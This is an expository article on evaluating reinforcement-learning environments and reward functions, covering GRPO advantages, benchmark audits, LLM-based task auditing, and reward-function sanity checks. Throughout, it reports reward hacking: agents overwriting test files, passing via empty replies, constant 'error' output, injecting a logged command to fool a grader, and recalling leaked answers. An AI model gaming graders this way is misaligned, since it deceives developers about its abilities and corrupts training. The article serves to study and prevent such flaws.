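# How reinforcement learning benchmark environments and reward functions should be evaluated

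## What is being evaluated, and against what

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by having it attempt a task, rating the attempt with a number, and adjusting the system so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. Researchers developed the method on games and simulated robots. AI companies now use it to teach their large language models to write software, search the web and operate office programs.

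Reinforcement learning requires an environment, which is the world the system acts in, and a reward function, which is the rule that turns its behaviour into a number. People build both, and both can contain mistakes. A system trained on a faulty reward function learns the behaviour that the fault rewards along with the intended skill, and a benchmark with a faulty environment ranks systems partly by how well they suit the fault. These mistakes are hard to notice because the number is often the only measure of success available.

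### The loop

A language model can, for example, be trained as a coding agent, which runs commands on a computer to fix a reported bug in an existing program. SWE-Gym, a public collection that *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) uses for training, has 2,438 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. Each task comes with a set of tests and the software needed to run the project. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of this kind of training, the agent uses shell commands to edit files and run code in a sandbox (an isolated machine with no internet connection). When it finishes, the project's tests run, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions in successful attempts more likely, and the agent tries again.

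The environment consists of the tasks, the starting states (here, the project as it stood before the fix), the actions the agent may take, and the rules by which those actions change the state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models the state as partly hidden. The agent sees the output of its commands but never the whole machine, so it must choose each action from the history so far. The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training changes this rule. A trajectory, written ξ, records the states, actions and outputs of one attempt in order. The grader is whatever computes the reward in practice. For the coding agent it is a test suite; elsewhere it may be a language model with a marking scheme, or a reward model trained on human ratings. A benchmark is an environment, or a set of tasks, that people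 use to compare agents or algorithms by score.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on comparing reward functions, give the standard form:

$$G(\xi)=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots, \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G(\xi)]$$

Here $r_t$ is the number that the reward function $R$ assigns to step $t$, given the state, the action and the next state, and $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average return. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 50 steps is multiplied by about 0.6. The coding agent gets one reward at the end, so without discounting its $J$ is its pass rate.

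Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable one. Raw differences in return depend on the units of the reward, so Skalse and colleagues divide by the whole range of returns that policies can reach. With the best policy as the point of comparison, this gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')}$$

which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

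### How a score becomes a change in the agent

A widespread training method for language models is group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in that paper), the grader scores every attempt, and the algorithm compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

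The result is the advantage of attempt $i$. A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. (Li and colleagues write the formula with a small constant added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero.)

For pass/fail rewards the formula simplifies. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes $q$ for the fraction of attempts in the group that pass. The mean is then $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so

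$$\hat{A}_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad \hat{A}_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

If two attempts out of eight pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one out of 64 passes, that attempt gets +7.94, so the formula reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The formula relies only on the grader's score to identify success, so if the one pass in 64 attempts is a cheat, it gets the same +7.94 as a correct repair would.

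### The reward intended and the reward computed

The intended reward is the score the designer would give if she could judge every attempt correctly. For the coding agent, it would be something like "the bug is gone and nothing else broke". The computed reward is "these tests pass". Suppose the best achievable policy fixes 90% of the bugs, the worst fixes none, and a given agent fixes 60% but passes the tests on 85%. The agent's regret under the intended reward is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9, or one third, which can't be calculated from the 85% pass rate.

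A grader can err by accepting a wrong attempt (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports false negatives in 1,091 of 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) recommend thinking of any practical reward function as a proxy for the true objective, not as its definition.

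An agent can get a high reward without doing the intended task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot-arm experiment whose designers wanted the agent to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution like this where a weaker one would have behaved more or less as intended. An environment that gave sensible results with older agents may therefore fail with newer, stronger ones, even if its code hasn't changed.

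In a toy world, researchers can define both the reward the agent receives and the reward they intend. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this in small text-based grid worlds, using a hidden reward to track the safety objective. In several environments, frontier models scored high on the observed reward but failed on the hidden one. A real software project has no hidden reward, because if a program could compute the intended reward, the designer would use it as the grader. Evaluators have to rely instead on samples that people judge by hand, deliberate attempts to break the grader, and observations of what agents do.

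### What the environment is for

How much a flaw matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. Krakovna and colleagues regard a loophole as unimportant when the purpose is to compare learning algorithms. A researcher who runs two algorithms on an Atari game wants to know which one maximises the given score better, and an agent that does so through a bug has still maximised it. The comparison should be supported by evidence that the difference between the algorithms repeats from run to run and that the environment is hard in the way the researcher wants to study.

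A comparison of agents is a claim about their ability, so a loophole matters as soon as one agent uses it. Other faults may not matter much. For example, a task with broken tests that no solution can pass lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change.

In training, that broken task yields zero advantage on every attempt and wastes computing time. A loophole is worse, because training repeats the task many times and reinforces whatever scores. Agents may not find the loophole during a single evaluation, so their good behaviour there is only weak evidence that the environment is safe to train on. Most of the money appears to go into environments for training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, quote an employee of one environment company who put requests for training at perhaps 10 to 20 times those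 for benchmarks. Their interviewees also described collecting successful attempts for a model to imitate, in which case a false positive goes into the training data as an example of a correct answer.

### Validity, exploitability, coverage

Validity is the degree to which success in an environment means having the ability, or doing the task, that the environment is supposed to measure. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the faults found while training teams of language-model agents across 147 environments. One environment asked agents to bet on cricket matches. Their bets won 61.8% of the time, against 57.5% for a calibrated market, which is consistent with the suspicion that the model had read about the matches in its original training text. If so, the score would measure memory instead of forecasting, even if the payouts were correct and the agents obeyed every rule.

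Exploitability is how easily an agent can obtain a high reward without doing the intended task. In another of these environments, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers run. A program that printed "error" whatever the input scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. The expected answers in such a test set may all be correct, and a real interpreter may be scored fairly, but a program that interprets nothing can still score highly. Reward hacking is gaining reward through a gap like this between the reward function and the intended task.

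Coverage is how much of the relevant states, solutions, data or behaviour an environment, grader or test set reaches. Even if every SWE-Gym task had perfect tests, a high score would be no evidence that a model can work in Java or build a program from scratch, because the tasks are all repairs to existing Python projects. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) observes that research on environment quality has mainly focused on whether individual environments are valid, which leaves open whether a pool of valid environments makes a good training distribution.

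These properties overlap. One could call remembering a cricket result an exploit, and a test suite that covers little of a program's behaviour is usually exploitable. They are worth separating because they require different fixes. The betting task needs new matches, the interpreter needs different scoring, and SWE-Gym needs more kinds of project.

The literature does not use these labels uniformly. Li and colleagues divide quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, while *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) divides it into implementation validity, semantic-intent alignment, diversity and difficulty calibration. In *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates environments automatically, validity is a precondition that an environment either meets or fails. *Tev* (2026) uses "exploit resistance" and "coverage axes" in close to the senses above, but it also uses "progress validity"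 for a condition on how partial credit rises as the work advances. Barber and Denain found that some people use even the word "environment" to mean one container with one task in it, while others use it to mean a whole collection. A reader told that an environment has passed a validity check therefore needs to find out what the check was.

### Three kinds of check

Environments can be inspected before any model is trained on them. For software tasks, *Sage-A1.5* (2026) applies the known fix, which must pass, and then submits an empty patch, which must earn zero. These two checks easily catch broken set-ups and rewards for doing nothing, but an empty patch is only the simplest wrong answer. *Tev* goes further and runs 14 probes designed to game each environment, all of which must score zero. Before any training, *TRON* (2026) generated 8,320 test problems from its 520 visual-reasoning environments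 and rewrote the 18 environments that fell below the top quality grade. All such inspection is limited by what the people writing the probes can imagine.

Training-level analysis means training policies on an environment or reward function and measuring the result, ideally under the intended reward or a stand-in for it. This tests what matters most to a buyer. Skalse and colleagues object that it is very expensive and that a bad outcome is hard to interpret, since either the reward or the optimisation may be at fault.

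Behaviour-level analysis examines the trajectories that agents produce, whether or not those agents are learning. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch and then every one to three days during the run, covering tens of thousands of sessions at a time. They looked for clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually indicate that an environment rewards some constant answer. They also rebuilt the finished work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did. The run ended with 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They report that many classes of fault were found in trajectories before they were found in the code, but they don't say how many. Trajectories can also show that a high score is misleading. In one grid world of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, models did well even on the hidden reward, but closer inspection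 showed that they had misunderstood the environment and behaved safely by accident.

### What buyers and builders ask for

Barber and Denain interviewed nine people and received written answers from nine more, at companies that sell environments, newer AI labs and frontier labs. The sample is small, some respondents have a product to sell, and the answers are opinions about priorities, but the respondents agree to a striking extent. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and it remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked", and another said that meeting that standard takes many rounds of revision.

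Difficulty came next. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The advantage formula explains both this minimum and why group size matters. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time will produce at least one success in about 73% of groups of 64, but in only 15% of groups of eight. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible, and one founder would accept such a task only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer. One suggestion was to drop a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time. This threshold is a judgement about where computing time is better used, and does not come from the formula, in which the average size of the push is the same at 70% as at 30%.

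The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Interviewees mostly said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000, while the company Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a defective task can waste more in computing than it cost to buy. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck" and said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at one lab complained about the many hastily built, buggy copies of websites offered as environments, and considered them useless.

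## Whether success means the task was done

People read a benchmark score as a statement about ability. If an agent passes 60% of a set of airline-booking tasks, they conclude that it can handle roughly 60% of such bookings. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split this inference into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark's builders want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a positive verdict if and only if the agent succeeded. Written as a chain:

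$$\text{ability}\iff\text{success}\iff\text{positive verdict}$$

An agent can complete a task without the ability being tested by taking a shortcut, and an agent that has the ability can fail because a tool is broken. The grader can also make mistakes, either by passing an agent that didn't do the task (a false positive) or by failing one that did (a false negative).

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

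Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used benchmarks and problems reported by other researchers, then turned the two conditions into a checklist of 43 items. Ten of these concern task validity. Builders should state which versions of tools the agent has, detect interruptions in outside services, clear all traces of one task before the next begins, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment at release. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could read them. Builders should also write an automatic solver to help confirm the set-up, and look into odd results from trial runs. For example, agents may keep failing easy tasks because those tasks are impossible, or succeed only on hard ones because there is a shortcut.

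Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on the grader. A grader that searches a reply for the right string must handle different wordings, negated answers, and agents that list every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, builders need evidence that it agrees with people. Test inputs for a program must be able to expose errors, so random negative numbers are a poor test of a function that returns zero for every negative number. A grader that compares the final state of a system must accept every state that a successful agent could leave behind, and it should also check the parts that should not have changed. The remaining 13 items are about reporting, such as publishing the grading code and estimating how much known flaws affect the scores.

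They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. They then ran experiments to measure how the flaws affected scores. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, which they revised using the checklist.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counts as success on deliberately impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
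| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | String matching ignores extra text, and a language-model judge accepts empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
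| CVE-Bench | The grader looked for a command in a log, not for its effect | 32.5 points too high |

τ-bench simulates customer service. In some airline tasks a customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. That agent scores 38%, which beats an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues cite the case under both conditions, once as a task that needs no knowledge of ticketing rules and once as a grader with too simple an idea of success, so the boundary between the two isn't always sharp.

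Some of these figures are worst cases. An agent that would have refused properly gets no undeserved credit from τ-bench's flaw. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) had broken, so the 28% figure can be right only if the tested agent would have solved all 13.

The CVE-Bench flaw involved an attack that tells a database to pause if some guess is true, then times the reply. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, so agents passed by putting the command anywhere in a query, whether or not it ran. Agents in trial runs also passed one kind of attack every time, which exposed a second flaw. They could reach a supposedly forbidden server directly, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

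### Auditing one task

Five questions cover much of the checklist for a single task. Can the task be solved? Does the instruction determine the answer? Does the grader check what the instruction requires? Does it fail an agent that does nothing? Does it pass a solution written independently of the reference solution?

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that makes a good test case. It comes from TMax, a collection of about 14,400 synthetic tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. The agent has to write a C program that takes a time T and finds the video frame with the largest timestamp not later than T. The program must use binary search, a method that repeatedly halves a sorted list.

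The task can be solved, since the video is there and the agent can extract every frame's timestamp and size. Whether a task can be solved is worth checking, because in another TMax task the agent had to audit a service's code, but the code folder was empty and the grader needed a reference file that nobody had created.

The instruction also determines the answer. For T = 2.6755, the latest qualifying frame has timestamp 2.6 and size 120. An ambiguous instruction would have two reasonable readings with different answers, and the grader would accept only one.

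The grader compares the agent's program with a reference program on the same queries, which appears to test directly what the instruction requires. Many graders check less than that. One TMax task required a C program that uses a particular operating-system feature to watch a folder for new log files. The grader looked only for a running process with the right name, some output files and the right totals, so a program in another language could pass. Graders can also be stricter than the instruction. In another task, the agent had to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. It wrote exactly that but failed because the grader's search pattern matched only "8080" without the address.

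An agent that does nothing leaves no program to compare with the reference, so it should fail.

The fault appears when somebody solves the task independently. The agent that Yao and colleagues observed sorted the timestamps, searched them and answered 120. It got a reward of zero because the reference program answers 97. H.264 video files store frames in decoding order, which can differ from display order, so the timestamps were unsorted. The reference program ran binary search on them anyway, although binary search only works on a sorted list. Running the reference through the grader can't detect this error, because the grader would be comparing the reference's answer with itself.

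*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, includes alternative solutions when checking its graders. Task authors label each alternative or defective submission before the grader runs, and a second person reviews the labels. After repairs, the graders accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and all 85 alternative ones, and rejected all 21 empty submissions. The results on alternative solutions are more informative because empty submissions are easy to reject.

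### When no agent solves a task

If every agent answers the video task correctly, its pass rate is zero. To a builder looking for hard tasks, that result is attractive.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of open language models, describes a pipeline that turned Stack Exchange questions and arXiv papers into 9,220 science tasks. An open model attempted each task four times, and the pass rate set the difficulty label. Some tasks scored zero out of four because they were flawed, not because they were hard. The leading cause was what the team calls a concordant bug, an error shared by the reference solution and the grader. If both derive the answer in the same wrong way, the reference solution passes and every correct answer fails.

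The team does not allow reference solutions and graders to share derivation code. It trusts a score of zero only after a separate check has substituted the expected answer into the original problem. For an equation, the check tests whether the two sides match after the substitution.

If all the failed attempts at a task give the same answer, the grader may be at fault. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on rebuilding old software with coding agents, reports that three models produced bit-for-bit identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference contained a scale factor that the specification had never defined. In another case from the same paper, four candidates agreed on the area of a polygon whose outline crossed itself, but the reference was right. One part of the software repaired the outline before measuring the area, and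 another did not. *K2-Horizon* gives an example of a deserved score of zero, in which all four attempts at a materials-science task divided by 1,000 in a unit conversion when they should have multiplied. Models can share a mistake, just as a reference and a grader can, so agreement among failed attempts is a reason to investigate but not enough to overrule the reference.

A grader may also be faulty if a weaker agent passes a task that a stronger one fails. This happened with an encryption task in *CalibForge* (2026), a system for generating command-line tasks. The grader required particular field names and a particular layout for the encrypted data, and the stronger agent had stored it differently. After the builders rewrote the grader to test the security properties under any layout, the stronger agent passed and the weaker one failed.

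The standard automatic check for a coding task is that its tests fail on the original code and pass with the known fix. This catches many broken set-ups, but *K2-Horizon* reports that the check becomes easy to satisfy when an agent writes both the environment and the grader. In early runs, the agent often wrote graders that ran no real tests, and some of the scripts the team screened out only checked whether the patch files existed. The pipeline eventually produced about 64,000 environments that passed validation, and the team rated 38,000 of them good enough for training.

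### Which way SWE-bench Verified erred

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which come from open-source Python projects. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 candidate tasks, each reviewed by three engineers, and it became a standard measure of coding agents. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one.

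They found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%), and the faults mostly made the tests reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, and they check all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

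Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could honestly pass any of them, the highest score without cheating would be 83.6%, only 2.7 percentage points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

SWE-bench Verified also has tests that accept wrong work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which incorrect patches passed the tests for 5.2% of its tasks, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and a task whose tests accept a wrong patch tends to look solved and stay out of such a sample. Because of how OpenAI chose the tasks, the 59.4% also can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

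GPT-5.2 passed some of the unfair tests, solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A pass on an over-narrow test can therefore be evidence that the model has been exposed to the answer.

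OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time the audit found faults that reject correct work as well as faults that accept incorrect work, such as tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. The best models had scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks.

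### Language models as auditors

Six engineers per task is expensive, and collections for training can have thousands of tasks. Yao and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 audit three collections of command-line tasks. It read the instruction, the grader and the files that define the environment, without running anything, and judged whether a competent agent that followed the instruction could understand the task and pass. It gave each task one of eight verdicts. A clean task has a clear instruction and a grader that really establishes whether the answer is right. The defects are:

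- a grader that passes work without the task being solved
- a mismatch between instruction and grader
- a mismatch between instruction and environment, such as a missing file
- a leaked answer
- an ambiguous instruction
- a trivial task
- anything else, such as a grader that crashes.

GPT-5.4 judged 35.8% of TMax clean, 10.1% of TermiGen and 3.3% of TerminalTraj. Weak graders were the most common defect in all three, at 40.4%, 51.4% and 67.2%. These figures depend on how strictly "defect" is defined. The log-watching task above counts as defective because its grader did not check how the program worked, but a buyer who cares only about the output might accept it.

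To check the labels, Yao and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 120 TMax tasks, 15 from each verdict, without seeing GPT-5.4's answers. The two models agreed on whether a task was clean or defective for 100 of the 120 tasks (83.3%). They chose the same verdict for only 22.5%, but one task can have several defects and each model had to pick one, so different verdicts don't always mean the models disagreed about the task.

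That number makes the audit look more reliable than it is. GPT-5.4 had labelled 105 of the 120 tasks defective, so a judge that called every task defective would have agreed with it more often than Claude did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.28. Claude confirmed 94 of the 105 defective labels but only 6 of the 15 clean ones. If those rates held across TMax, Claude would call about 21% of it clean instead of 35.8%, but this is a rough estimate because it relies on only 15 clean labels.

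Yao and colleagues conclude that the audit is useful for removing tasks with obvious defects, but that its clean labels need more caution. Even when both models agree on a label, it may be wrong, since neither ran the tasks and the comparison included no human verdict. The researchers also dropped from their training set every remaining task that GPT-5.4 failed in two attempts. By their totals, this removed roughly 1,600 tasks that GPT-5.4 had itself labeled clean. The filter presumably removed some broken tasks along with others that were merely hard.

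OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared an agent-assisted review with a human one. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents examined them, with access to the code and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Here too, the model auditors seem to have missed defects more often than they reported false ones. Because both reviews covered only the filtered tasks, neither total includes faults in tasks the filter missed.

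### Two versions of one robot

In classic control tasks, a formula computes the reward from the simulator's state, so there is less room for error in grading what happened. It is more doubtful that success demonstrates ability. Researchers usually present these scores as evidence about a learning algorithm, and few care about the simulated robot for its own sake. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) proposes a minimum requirement for such claims: an algorithm that does well in one environment should also do well in others with similar objectives.

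The test used Hopper, a one-legged figure that has to hop forward. Two popular collections, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, each have a version, and both run on the same physics engine. Gym's version rewards the robot for staying upright and for moving forward, subtracts a small penalty for effort, and ends the attempt if the robot falls. DeepMind's version has one more joint and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls at the start, and the robot gets no reward while it is down.

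Voelcker and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times with the same settings in both versions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns directly from experience, solved the Gym version but struggled with DeepMind's. Two other algorithms, MBPO and ALM, also learn a model of the environment and train on experience that the model generates. They matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in DeepMind's version. A researcher who used only Gym would therefore recommend MBPO and ALM over SAC, even though SAC did better in DeepMind's version.

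The rule that ends an attempt after a fall can't explain most of the difference. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version, MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. The rule did matter for DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn a set of skills that are easy to tell apart. Its original paper shows a variety of hopping movements in Gym. In DeepMind's version, where falling does not end the attempt, DIAYN learned to collapse into different static poses.

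The reversal extends beyond Hopper. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks. MBPO did better across the Gym tasks. On the DeepMind tasks, its results ranged from matching SAC to complete failure, and on six of them it never improved on a random policy. MBPO is SAC plus experience generated by a learned model, so they could attribute the failure to that addition. ALM showed the same pattern. The failure may be partly due to the learned model being less accurate on the DeepMind tasks. Its prediction error settled below 25% on all six Gym tasks and above 100% on DeepMind's Hopper tasks. However, attempts to fix this and other suspected causes did not consistently close the gap.

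The two Hoppers have different joints and rewards, which could explain why algorithms rank differently on them. Voelcker and colleagues accept that the problems differ, but argue that differences of this size should not matter so much if the benchmark stands for a wider class of problems. They contrast Hopper with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the ranking of models held when researchers collected a new test set. A result in Gym's Hopper is still sound for that environment, but it is weak evidence that an algorithm is good at teaching robots to move, which is the claim most users of Hopper want to make.

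By late 2024 other papers had cited MBPO about 1,000 times, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that had tried it on the DeepMind tasks. They attribute this partly to the computing time required. With the original code, their comparison on the six tasks where MBPO fails would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor, so they had to write a faster version, which took about four days.

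## Checking a reward function against human judgements of outcomes

The two versions of Hopper compute reward by different formulas, and a formula can run without error while rewarding the wrong thing. A designer can look for such mistakes by training an agent, but it is quicker to take two trajectories that people can easily rank, add up the reward each would receive, and check that the better one gets the higher return.

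Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed this test and several related ones in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They note that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better.

### A crash or a parked car

Their main comparison is between a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

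The paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used a reward function that gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of added speed. It subtracts up to 0.00002 points for collision damage, and up to 2 points each for driving onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes halfway gets

$$G(\text{crash})=500+3-0.00002-2\approx 501,\qquad G(\text{idle})=0.$$

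A completed drive has a return of 1,003, so the reward function ranks safe arrival highest. But an agent that always crashes halfway gets a far higher return than one that never sets off.

Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven, from the CIRL system, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle. It also adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h makes up the 100 points in about 0.17 seconds. The crash has a return of 16,900. Terms that look sensible for a single step can add up to an unreasonable total over many steps.

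These estimates required assumptions about speeds and route lengths, although Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable choices to give the same ordering. One of the seven functions was for a racing video game, where crashing does less harm. The estimates also leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would be unlikely to improve the functions' results, because discounting shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the rewards collected earlier.

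In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls the search for mismatched preferences the most powerful method he knows of for finding faults in a reward function. One mismatch is enough to prove a fault, but it doesn't measure how serious the fault is.

### The eight sanity checks

Comparing preferences is one of eight checks that Knox et al. propose. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning that the designer should look more closely. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them in detail, usually by writing to the authors.

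| Check | What to look for | Failure means | Driving papers, or an example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for how the agent behaves as well as for outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Fault | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | A higher return for a trajectory that people agree is worse | Fault | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | A higher expected return for taking risks that people would refuse | Fault | 9 of 9 |
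| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that the reward encourages | Fault | One clear case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attribute | An outcome people care about has no effect on the reward | Warning | Example: passengers' comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Warning | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
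| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until a test agent behaved well | Warning | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step | Warning | 9 of 10 |

In the 13 papers that used shaping, the reward functions rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These habits are wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

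Fuel is a real cost, so a reward function can reasonably penalize its use, even though this might seem to discourage a car from accelerating to avoid a collision. If the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, an agent that trades one against the other produces a better result overall. Accepting more collisions to keep the car perfectly centred does not improve the overall result.

Some forms of shaping are provably harmless. The best known, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a trajectory that never ends, almost all of these additions cancel:

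$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every trajectory from the same starting state s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight discussed this kind of guarantee or explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function, and reporting the return under both.

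Trial-and-error reward design is only a warning sign, because it is sometimes legitimate. The designer may learn more about what she wants by watching an agent, and can then correct the reward. But she risks fitting the reward to one algorithm and one set of training conditions, as experts often did in later experiments.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

Two of the nine reward functions did give the parked car a higher return than the crash. To test them further, Knox and colleagues compared staying parked with a gamble, in which the car sets off and arrives with probability p or crashes with probability 1 − p. At some value of p, called the indifference point, the two options have the same expected return:

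$$G(\text{idle})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose success returns 10, idling 0 and a crash −50. Then 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. The crash happens halfway, so the car covers another half trip before it. The distance per collision is

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{trip length}=5.5\text{ trip lengths}.$$

If trips are 10 km long, this reward function gives driving a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car travels more than 55 km per crash.

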